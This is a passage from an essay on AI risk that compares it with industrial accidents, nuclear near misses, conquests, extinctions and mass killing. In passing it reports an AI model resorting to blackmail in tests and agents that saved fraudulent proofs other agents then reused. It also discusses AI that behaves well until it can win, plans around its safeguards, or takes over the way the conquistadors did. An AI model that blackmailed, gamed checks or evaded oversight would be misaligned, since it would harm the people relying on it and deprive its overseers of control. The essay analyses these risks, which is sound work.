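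*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments, a skill researchers often call taste. Claude Opus 5.5 planned experiments on eight open-ended problems, a separate coding agent ran them, and Claude interpreted the results. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each problem. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in a year.

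These results are compatible, because AI may be better than people at choosing experiments on a problem someone has already set, but worse at inventing new methods. If so, invention will limit the pace until AI improves at that too. However, Epoch AI tested only one invention, and the three-month doubling suggests that results from October 2026 may soon be out of date.

### Time for trial and error

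Even if AI speeds up AI research, progress need not explode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI takes 12 months to become twice as capable and that each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is:

months = 12 × (1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k)

Ten doublings take about 78 months if k is 0.9 and just under 24 if k is 0.5. The formula does not apply when k is exactly one, but every doubling then takes 12 months, so ten take 120. If research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, k is above one and progress slows. Google DeepMind's steady index suggests that k has been near one so far, while TasteVal gives some reason to expect k to fall.

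The blackmail problem gives a rough idea of how long a repair takes. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025 and, that November, Claude Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail in the same tests. At six months per repair, developers could make 20 repairs one after another in 120 months, but only four in 24 months. The last five doublings in those 24 months take about three weeks in total, so nobody could find a fault in one of those generations and fix it before the next arrived.

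AI could also speed up repairs, as MacAskill hopes, if companies used enough of it for safety research. But some steps would still take time. Testing how an agent behaves over six months takes six months, and better computers do not make legislatures pass laws faster.

Trial and error also works only if humanity survives the early failures, as it did with steamboats. If AI systems keep failing visibly while they are weak, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, a slower pace gives people more chances to learn, and the outcome depends on whether they use them. If a system behaves well until it can win, as Bensinger fears, extra years alone would give no warning, and would help only if researchers used them to learn how to detect such a system before it acted.

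## What accidents and near misses show about chance and structure

Trial and error has made many dangerous machines safer, but serious accidents still happen to organizations with decades of practice. Investigators can usually name a small chance event that set an accident off, such as a stuck valve. But Reason argued in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990) that several disasters began with mistakes people had made long before the emergency. Each mistake was necessary for the disaster, but none was enough to cause it alone.

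Accidents have both triggers and standing conditions. In a forest fire, the trigger might be a dropped match and the standing condition months without rain. If the forest is so dry that any spark would set it alight, catching one careless smoker only postpones the fire. A fire that needed a rare combination of wind, heat and carelessness was closer to bad luck.

### Why some accidents are normal

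The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Ohio University's *Book Review* of his *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes the accident. About a cup of water leaked from a seal and probably caused a false signal, which stopped two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the pumps' valves closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the warning lights. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open. Its indicator light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut.

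All these failures happened within 13 seconds. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and about a third of the cooling water escaped. Meanwhile, the operators followed standard procedure and reduced the flow of emergency water, because their instruments made it look as if the system was getting too full.

Perrow blamed two features of the plant. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw and operators cannot understand in time. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since physics lectures can continue when a historian falls ill. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that some accident is inevitable in such a system, though no particular accident is. He called these accidents "normal" because the system's structure makes them inevitable,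 even if they are rare.

More safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety at the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should abandon systems of this kind if an accident could be catastrophic. His argument has the same form as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about superintelligence. In both, disaster is inevitable if people build the technology, so the safe choice is not to build it.

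### Organizations that rarely fail

In 1984 three researchers at Berkeley, Todd LaPorte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began studying organizations that did dangerous work with few accidents, which they called high-reliability organizations. Their examples included air traffic control and two US Navy aircraft carriers. They attributed the low accident rates to leaders who put safety first, crews who could act on their own judgment, backups for important equipment, and careful study of near misses. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and only seven in 2015. The Navy had fewer aircraft in 2015, but not a hundred times fewer, so flying had become much safer.

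Dulac and colleagues think these examples support Perrow more than they refute him. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so a controller has time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel its flights in bad weather, which is harder in wartime.

They also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was adding backups. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, simplify a design, or loosen the connections between its parts. They don't have to foresee every accident, since lifeboats save passengers whatever sinks the ship. Safer designs are often slower or less efficient. The best reading of the dispute seems to be that Perrow identified designs that make accidents likely, and that people can often choose other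 designs if they accept these drawbacks.

However, no design can allow for everything. In 1988, part of the cabin roof tore off Aloha Airlines Flight 243 over Hawaii. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the accident to challenge the idea that every failure comes from an error someone could have foreseen. Engineers' knowledge is always incomplete, and some gaps show up only when something breaks. The problem is worse for new technologies, because people have had little time to find the gaps.

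### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard test for Perrow's theory because the armed forces had strict discipline, plenty of money and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war, so they should have been able to avoid normal accidents if any organization could.

Sagan found near misses anyway. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and fired. The sabotage alarm went out to other bases, but at an airfield in Wisconsin it instead set off the alarm that ordered fighters into the air. The pilots believed a war had started and were in their nuclear-armed aircraft when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

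Three days later, American radar operators reported a missile attack from Cuba. A satellite had appeared on their screens just as someone was running a test tape that simulated an attack. Commanders learned that the report was a mistake only when nothing exploded.

In *Limits of safety*, a summary of this research, Sagan gives three reasons why such organizations cannot be perfectly safe. Backup devices can share a hidden flaw and fail together. Tight coupling spreads failures quickly. Members also have their own interests, which limit how much the organization learns from accidents. For example, an officer whose unit nearly caused a disaster has little to gain from publicizing it.

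None of these events started a war, and a defender of high reliability theory can say that the safeguards worked. Sagan thought that luck and individual common sense, rather than the safeguards, had often kept the events from escalating. The officer on the runway prevented a dangerous takeoff, but no designer had planned on him. A takeoff would still have been several steps short of a war. So the evidence that the system kept producing dangerous mistakes is stronger than the evidence that any one of them would have led to war.

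### A submarine near Cuba

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet submarines set out for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The American crews hunting them did not know about these torpedoes. On 27 October they forced one submarine, B-59, to the surface. Many people believe that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, then saved the world.

The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept unit, and appears in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. In his version, the Americans were dropping explosives around the submerged submarine as a signal to surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and shouted "We will die, but we will sink them all". He then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, calmed down, and decided to surface.

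The National Security Archive (2022) gives a different account, from Ryurik Ketov, captain of one of the other submarines. In his telling, the dangerous moment came after B-59 surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it, shone searchlights at it and fired their cannons nearby. Savitsky thought he was under attack, called for an emergency dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

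Peace News summarizes a third version, by the historian Serhii Plokhy, which draws on the memories of two other crew members. In this version, Savitsky called for the torpedo twice, once underwater and once on the surface. The second time, the signal Arkhipov saw was an American destroyer's apology for the aircraft.

Arkhipov himself played the incident down. In a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he said the searchlights had blinded the captain, Savitsky, who could not give orders until he saw that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. But Arkhipov added that if Savitsky had dived at once, nobody below would have stopped to ask whether the attack was real. He did not mention his own part in the decision.

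Plokhy concludes in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think* that luck did more than anything else to prevent nuclear war in 1962. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* calls the B-59 story contradictory oral history and agrees with a historian who put the chance of nuclear war at "exceedingly small". The witnesses spoke decades later, and one of them, Ketov, was not on board. One angry order would not have been enough to fire, since other officers apparently had to agree. If the submarine had fired, President Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond.

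The background conditions are less disputed. The temperature in B-59 had reached about 50°C, the air was foul, and men were fainting. Radio contact with Moscow was unreliable, so the officers followed the crisis through snatches of American public broadcasts. The US Navy was signalling with explosions, which the crew had good reason to fear. The danger therefore did not depend only on Savitsky's temper. The Navy also forced two of the other three submarines to the surface, and their captains did not fire. Arkhipov was not aboard either of them, so restraint did not depend only on him.

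### A false alarm near Moscow

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he was not sure. He reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radar detected no missiles. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors.

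Petrov later said that his colleagues were career soldiers who might have passed the warning on, whereas he had trained as an engineer. He was on duty partly by chance. But his job was to report, and he could not launch anything. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nobody could have decided to use nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single warning system. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, however, argued that the Soviet system at the time expected an attack and was ready to retaliate very quickly. Less than four weeks before the warning, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people aboard.

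An unlucky alignment of sun, clouds and satellite triggered the false alarm that Petrov faced. The conditions that made it dangerous were already in place: a warning system that could mistake sunlight for missiles, leaders who would have had only minutes to decide, and enough mistrust to make an attack believable. If Petrov had reported an attack, the risk of war would have risen, but nobody can say whether to 1% or to 50%. His case is better evidence that the warning system was dangerous than that one man prevented nuclear war.

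### Bhopal

Just after midnight on 3 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Water had got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous liquid, and started a runaway reaction. The company blamed sabotage by an employee, while other investigators blamed workers who were washing out nearby pipes.

Either way, the plant was unprepared for the reaction. It stored about 40 tonnes of the chemical in one tank. Managers had shut down the refrigeration that would have slowed the reaction, and the tower that should have burned off escaping gas was out of service. Many poor families lived right beside the plant.

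Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate, the chemical that leaked at Bhopal, in Institute, West Virginia, so its record there is close to a second trial. Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, recounts that American inspectors visited the plant soon after Bhopal and approved it. Nine months later it had a similar leak, which put about 135 people in hospital. The gas was less toxic than at Bhopal, and the wind was favorable. The inspectors came back and found "an accident waiting to happen". The company promised to store less methyl isocyanate but soon went back to storing large amounts. In 2008, under a new owner, an explosion at the plant killed two workers and came close to releasing methyl isocyanate. Luck had a lot to do with why Institute fared better than Bhopal, but not with why it kept having accidents.

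### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were running a safety test to see whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. An electricity grid controller had delayed the test by about ten hours, so it fell to the night shift. The reactor's power dropped too far, and the operators pulled out most of the control rods to raise it. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the reactor exploded.

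The first official Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident put most of the blame on the operators, who had broken rules. An international review in 1992 put much more of it on the reactor. The control rods had graphite sections that could briefly increase the reaction at the bottom of the core as the rods went in. Boiling also sped up the reaction. Soviet specialists had seen signs of both problems years earlier, but nobody had properly warned the operators. The test triggered the accident, but the standing conditions were a reactor that could explode when operators tried to shut it down and a culture of secrecy that kept them from knowing this.

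In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), Perrow wrote that a normal accident happens even though everyone tries very hard to be safe. At Bhopal and Chernobyl, he argued, managers had not tried, and better management could have prevented both accidents. He therefore did not see them as confirmation of his theory, although MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) treats them that way.

A preventable accident may still have been likely, if the conditions that made managers careless would have made their successors careless too. But people can change such conditions. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Soviet engineers altered the control rods and fuel of the other reactors of the same type. One of the remaining reactors at Chernobyl ran until 2000, several others still run in Russia, and none has exploded.

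### The outbreak of the First World War

Governments chose to fight the First World War, so it was not an accident in the same sense, but few of them wanted the war they got. Its trigger depended heavily on chance. On the morning of 28 June 1914, a conspirator's bomb failed to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. Later that day, his driver took a wrong turn and stopped near another conspirator, Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke.

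Historians still disagree about the underlying conditions that led to the First World War. Fritz Fischer, in a 1961 book published in English as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, argued that Germany's leaders wanted to expand their power and knowingly risked a European war when they backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia. If he was right, they might have used another pretext if the archduke had lived. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), holds several governments responsible. In his account, leaders misjudged one another and took risks whose consequences they did not understand, but a different outcome remained possible until late in the crisis. Clark's critics think he is too easy on Germany.

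On Fischer's view, the war depended less on Princip and more on a small group in Berlin, who could have chosen differently, while on Clark's it depended on many people at once. Neither view implies that the war was unconditionally inevitable.

Europe's powers came through crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, Bosnia in 1908 and the Balkans in 1912 without a general war. That could mean peace was fairly secure until some bad luck in 1914, or that leaders kept taking the same risk until it led to war.

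### How small risks add up

Even a small risk can make disaster likely if people run it often enough. If the chance of a disaster is p each year, the chance of at least one in n years is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within a century is about 63%, and within 500 years it is more than 99%. Whatever set it off would look like a fluke, and people could rightly say that it need not have happened that year. Any particular disaster can therefore be contingent even though it is nearly certain that one will happen eventually.

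Repeated risk makes catastrophe inevitable only if the hazard rate, the chance of a disaster in a given year if none has happened before, does not fall too fast. Suppose it starts at 1% but people reduce it by a twentieth every year. The chance of a disaster is then about 18% over the first century and hardly rises after that, however long one waits. Anyone who argues that catastrophe is inevitable for this reason has to explain why people would not reduce the risk fast enough.

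Hazard rates can rise as well as fall. Craig, in *Testing Organisation Man*, thinks accidents like those Sagan found will probably cause a nuclear war eventually, partly because organizations cut corners once the danger seems to have passed. Perrow gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sharply increased its inspections of power plants after some embarrassing near misses. It cut them back after a senator whose campaigns the industry had helped to fund threatened to halve its budget.

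No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but this record is less reassuring than it seems. With a yearly risk of 3.6%, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war (0.964⁸¹ ≈ 0.05). So at the usual 95% level of confidence, the record rules out only yearly risks above about 3.6%. The chance of a nuclear war in the next century would be 97% at that rate, but under 10% at a yearly risk of 0.1%, which fits the record even better. The calculation assumes the same risk every year, though 1962 was surely more dangerous than 1995.

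Near misses can narrow this range, which is why the arguments about Arkhipov and Petrov matter. Suppose there have been ten serious near misses. If each had a 10% chance of becoming a nuclear war, the chance of at least one war was 65%, and humanity has been lucky. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one war was about 10%, and survival was likely.

### The disasters nobody could record

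Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that estimates of the worst risks are biased because some disasters would leave nobody to count them. People can look back only on a history in which their ancestors survived, so the record will contain too few of the events that would have wiped those ancestors out.

Suppose a catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, struck half of 1,000 inhabited planets, and people survived on only a tenth of the planets it struck. There would then be people on 550 planets, and only 50 of these would have the catastrophe in their past. If the survivors pooled their records, they would estimate its frequency at 9%, when the true figure was 50%.

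The main objection is that survival is still evidence of safety. Suppose 1,000 people each receive a revolver. Half of the revolvers are empty, and half have a bullet in one of six chambers. Each person fires at herself 20 times, spinning the cylinder before each shot. About 13 of the 500 people with loaded guns survive, as do all 500 with empty guns. Although nobody who died can report the result, a survivor should be about 97% confident that her gun was empty. Similarly, critics argue that a long human history is more likely if the world is fairly safe, so people may count their own existence as evidence of safety.

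Defenders can reply that one's own existence should not count as evidence, because nobody could have observed the alternative. Philosophers have not settled this, but the example of the revolvers makes the reply hard to accept. The bias is much smaller for disasters that leave many survivors. Most nuclear wars would probably leave plenty of people to record them, so the 81 years are modest evidence. But anyone who looks for a past disaster that killed everyone is certain to find none, so better evidence about such disasters comes from near misses and from studying how they would work.

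### Where AI resembles these systems

AI has the features that worried Perrow. Nobody can foresee everything a large model will do, and connected agents can affect one another faster than people can follow. When some of Google DeepMind's agents saved fraudulent proofs in a shared library, for example, other agents found and used them within minutes. Sienicki and Sienicki add that important institutions may fail together if many of them depend on the same models or infrastructure. Sagan's point about backups also applies, because a company that uses one AI system to check another gains little if both learned the same blind spot from the same data.

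Perrow's preferred remedy was to build systems in modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest. Companies could do something similar by giving agents separate records, limiting how fast they can act on one another's work, and using models from different developers for important checks. As in air traffic control, this would make the work somewhat slower.

AI differs from nuclear reactors in two ways that weaken the comparison. Safety engineering for reactors assumes that failures are not deliberate, so its methods may give too much confidence when an AI system can plan a way around its safeguards. More encouragingly, although an undiscovered fault in a model is present in every copy, a developer that finds it can correct every copy it runs within days, whereas rebuilding the control rods of a fleet of reactors takes years.

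Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers whether people can keep handling dangerous technologies as they mostly have, by allowing them and fixing problems as they appear. He thinks this has worked for thousands of innovations, despite slow responses to asbestos and leaded petrol, and will work for AI in the short term, but he doubts it will keep working with superintelligence. He worries mainly that superintelligence would make terrible weapons cheap enough for small groups to build, even if no system ever escapes control. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to end the world with chemical and biological weapons, and killed dozens of people. It had educated recruits and plenty of sarin but lacked the skill to do more harm.

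In that case, the n in the formula would count groups as well as years. If 1,000 groups could each start a global catastrophe, and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a catastrophe that year would be 63%. These numbers are invented, and most groups have no wish to destroy the world. But the example shows why an accident record from a few hundred reactors, or from nine nuclear powers, may be a poor guide to a technology that millions of people can use. Aligning one company's model would not remove this risk if others could build or buy an unaligned one. Controls on the equipment for making viruses would reduce the risk whichever model a group used.

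## What mass killing, conquest and extinction show about the strong and the weak

Aum Shinrikyo wanted to end the world but lacked the skill. Other groups have had both the will and the means to destroy whole societies. Their history gives some support, but less than people often suppose, to two lessons that people who fear AI often draw from it. The first is that the more capable displace the less capable, so superintelligence would displace people. The second is that modern organization makes mass killing likely.

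### Cortés and Pizarro as precedents

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. The Spaniards knew little about Mexico, and in 1520 Cortés had to march back to the coast to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses both men in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), along with Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. He concludes that a small force can sometimes take over a large region quickly, even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents'. An AI might therefore not need miraculous weapons to take over.

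Cortés won largely by gathering allies. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without such allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades and gave Cortés warriors, food and a refuge. Empires in the region usually taxed the cities they defeated and left local rulers in place, so the Tlaxcaltecs had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed.

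Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next fight. If a force of 500 people doubled with every victory, it would number 128,000 after eight. With a 90% chance of winning each time, it would have a 43% chance of winning all eight. If five such expeditions tried independently, there would be a 94% chance that at least one succeeded. Cortés came close to losing everything more than once and could easily have failed, but the Aztec empire may still have been fairly likely to fall to some Spanish expedition.

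Lists of conquerors cannot show how often small forces win, because they leave out the losers. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on AI risk, adds the Normans, the Manchus and the East India Company, all of whom also won. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés defeated in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and much the same weapons as Cortés, but only four of the men reached Mexico alive. Kokotajlo says most failed expeditions in the Americas found no empire to conquer and starved. That is a fair reply, but it suggests that large empires were easier to take over than scattered villages. A conqueror could capture an emperor, recruit his resentful subjects and collect his taxes. How easily an AI could take over might similarly depend on how centralized human societies were before it tried.

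### The part that disease played

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 regional estimates and put the population of the Americas before 1492 at about 60 million. That population fell by about 90% over the following century. PRI (2019) puts the deaths at 56 million, about a tenth of humanity at the time. These figures are uncertain, since other estimates of the original population range from 10 to 120 million (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022, *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*).

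Scholars also disagree about the causes. The most widely accepted view is that smallpox, measles and other diseases killed most of these people because they had no immunity. Others think disease was only one of several causes, along with killing, forced removal, famine and falling birth rates. Collen and colleagues find the question unsettled, partly because witnesses could identify diseases only by their symptoms. The causes also made one another worse. People driven from their fields went hungry, which made them more likely to die of measles.

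Most of the deaths from disease came after Cortés's victory, so the total death toll doesn't show how much disease helped him. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* estimates that it killed 5 to 8 million of Mexico's 25 million people within six months. That is between a fifth and a third of the population, far less than 90%.

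Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three long histories. Kokotajlo points out that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, that the city's defenders still had an enormous army, and that no plague helped the Portuguese. Critics answer that besides reducing numbers, an epidemic kills commanders and stops people from tending their crops. The critics are more convincing on Peru, where an epidemic probably killed the emperor and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, Cortés's allies seem to have mattered at least as much as disease.

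The death toll is therefore poor evidence that greater intelligence prevails. The Spaniards did not understand the diseases they carried. In tropical Africa, malaria helped keep Europeans out of most of the interior until the nineteenth century. The lesson for AI may be more about pathogens, which a hostile person or system could spread on purpose, than about cunning.

### Peoples who survived

Conquest usually ended in displacement and much less often in the extinction of a whole people. The Tlaxcaltecs bargained for partial self-government and kept it for the rest of the sixteenth century. In southern Chile, the Mapuche took up horses and had no single ruler whom the Spanish could capture. They drove the Spanish out of most of their land around 1600 and stayed independent until Chile conquered them in the late nineteenth century.

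Some peoples did die out. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, report that colonization destroyed about three quarters of the known Indigenous societies in Brazil. Among the 238 surviving societies they studied, most of those with records from the time of contact had lost more than 80% of their people. The median low point was 108 people, yet most surviving societies were growing again within ten years. Immigration and mergers between groups explain some of the growth, but high birth rates also contributed.

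In *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015) examined 117 epidemics and found that they killed a smaller share of people in societies that had been in peaceful contact with outsiders for longer. Immunity and experience seem to have improved people's chances of survival.

In simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, group size mattered most to whether a group survived. A group of two people had a 98% chance of dying out within a century, while a group of more than 500 had almost no chance of doing so. Something that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave 800,000 people alive, and some of them would probably live in groups large enough to recover. To cause extinction, an AI would have to keep hunting the survivors or make the planet uninhabitable, whereas an AI whose only goal was power could stop much earlier.

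### Large animals after humans arrived

Other species have often fared worse than conquered peoples. Australia and the Americas lost most of their largest animals in the millennia after people arrived. Scientists disagree about how much changes in climate contributed, but the human role is clearer in New Zealand. Nine species of moa, a flightless bird, lived there when Polynesians settled around 1300, and all nine were extinct within about two centuries.

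Hunters could drive a species to extinction without intending it or even noticing. Suppose a population of 100,000 slow-breeding animals can grow by at most 3% a year, and hunters kill 5% of them each year. The population then shrinks by 2% a year, which is hard to see in any one season, and after 300 years about 230 animals remain.

Africa kept more of its large animals, perhaps because they had evolved alongside human hunters and were warier of them. People have also saved species they cared about. Hunters killed the last wild European bison in the 1920s, and conservationists rebuilt the herds from about 50 captive animals. As with American horses, the recovery depended on what people wanted, which is why pessimists focus so much on what an AI would want.

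Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, uses such cases to estimate a starting probability for AI risk. Freitas-Groff finds events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, counts how often they ended badly, and then adjusts for the differences. For the arrival of a much more intelligent species, the measures of extinction range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%. A different way of averaging gives 0.5%. Freitas-Groff also looks at asteroids, past inventions, governments and faulty products. Across all of these, the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six. The estimated share of humanity's resources that AI would control ranges from 5% to 60%.

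These ranges are too wide to support firm conclusions, and they depend on which past events people compare AI to. Comparing it to humans arriving among animals gives a high estimate, while comparing it to earlier inventions usually gives a lower one. By all of these comparisons, AI is more likely to take over a large share of the world's resources than to kill everyone.

### Whether intelligence causes extinction

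In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay written after the extinction statement of May 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject the claim that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. They know of no example that does not involve humans. In the late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of land plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction. Three quarters of all species died out, including many that were surely more intelligent than plants.

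Richards and colleagues say that one species ends another by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and that AI does none of these today. People supply AI's electricity and chips, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive, much as people need the plants that make oxygen. It could do without people only if machines ran every mine, port, power station and chip factory. They expect this to take a long time because robotics advances more slowly than software, and each step toward it would give people a chance to intervene. They do not rule out extinction but, like Bender, they worry that talk of it distracts from present harms.

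Critics reply that humans are the relevant exception. For most of the history of life, differences in intelligence were too small to outweigh poison, size or speed, but the difference between humans and other animals was large enough to put nearly every other species at the mercy of humans. Critics also point out that AI depends on people only for now, and that companies and governments have reasons to automate the production of the supplies it needs.

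Richards and colleagues are right that greater intelligence does not inevitably lead to extinction. But the example of plants is not very reassuring, because plants did enormous damage without any intelligence or hostility. Dependence is also a weaker protection than it sounds. People depend on plants in general but have still driven many plant species to extinction, and an AI could likewise need power-station engineers without needing eight billion people.

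The strongest part of the Noema argument is its checkpoints, because people can watch how far automation has gone. They would also have to be willing to stop it, and the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe would put those who stopped at a disadvantage.

### How Germany came to murder Europe's Jews

The other lesson concerns organization. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, most of them between 1941 and 1945. Historians have argued for decades about how this happened. Intentionalists, such as Lucy Dawidowicz, hold that Hitler meant to kill the Jews long before the war and waited for his opportunity. In January 1939 he told the German parliament that a world war would bring "the annihilation of the Jewish race in Europe".

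Functionalists, such as Hans Mommsen and Martin Broszat, doubt that Hitler had a plan for the Holocaust. In their account, rival officials competed for favor by proposing ever harsher measures, and each measure created a crisis that led to a harsher measure. For example, officials forced Jews into ghettos without enough food, then cited hunger and disease there as reasons to get rid of them. Mommsen called this process cumulative radicalization.

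Functionalists can point out that German policy before 1941 aimed mainly to drive Jews out. In 1940 officials were still planning to deport them to Madagascar. Many of the deportees would have died, but the plan would have made little sense if officials had already settled on immediate murder. Intentionalists can answer that officials would hardly have started killing people across a whole continent without Hitler's approval.

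Christopher Browning takes a middle position in *The Origins of the Final Solution* (2004), arguing that Hitler had no blueprint but made the decisive choices himself in the summer and autumn of 1941, when victory over the Soviet Union seemed close. By then, officials in the occupied territories had begun killing on a large scale and were proposing more.

If the intentionalists are right, the Holocaust depended heavily on Hitler gaining and keeping power. If the functionalists are right, removing him might have changed less, because the pressure came from many people. In Browning's account, the outcome could still have been different as late as 1941. All three accounts attribute the genocide to choices people made under an ideology that singled out Jews, so none of them implies that modern states drift into genocide by themselves.

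### Bureaucracy and killing at close range

The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) that modern bureaucracy was necessary for the Holocaust, though not enough to cause it. Modern offices divide work into small tasks and judge people by how well they do them. One official listed Jewish property and another scheduled trains, and each could think of himself as good at his job without having to see anyone die.

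This explains much about the deportations, but German forces and their helpers also shot about two million Jews, usually at close range. Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows Reserve Police Battalion 101, mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 its commander ordered the men to kill about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów, and offered to excuse the older men who did not feel able to do it. About a dozen of the nearly 500 men stepped forward at once. Others dropped out during the day, but most kept shooting, with no paperwork or distance to hide what they were doing.

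The 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed at least half a million Tutsi in about 100 days, many of them by machete. Officials, militias and a radio station organized the killing, so organization mattered there too, though advanced machinery did not. Nearly every modern state has a large bureaucracy, and most have never used it for genocide. Bauman's argument therefore supports the claim that modern organization makes mass killing possible on a larger scale, but not the claim that such killing is likely.

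### A famine made by policy

Governments can also kill on this scale without intending to. In 1958 China's leaders forced farmers into huge communes and sent many of them to make steel or build dams. To please their superiors, local officials reported a grain harvest nearly twice its real size, and the state took grain according to those reports. If a village harvested 100 tonnes but its leaders claimed 200, a state that took 30% of the claimed harvest would take 60 tonnes, leaving the village 40 to eat instead of 70.

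In the summer of 1959 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy. Mao Zedong dismissed him and began a campaign against people with similar views, which gave officials even more reason to hide the hunger. The government kept exporting grain. Most estimates of deaths between 1959 and 1961 range from about 15 million to 45 million. They differ because the records are poor and researchers disagree about how many people would have died in normal years.

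The famine was not inevitable, even under the same government. Some provinces suffered much less than their neighbors, partly because their leaders applied the policy less zealously. The famine ended after the leadership loosened the commune system and imported grain. The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines do not happen in functioning democracies with a free press, because newspapers report hunger and voters punish governments that ignore it. An AI company that punished employees for reporting failures would lose similar warnings, which it needs to learn by trial and error.

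### Making more than people can imagine

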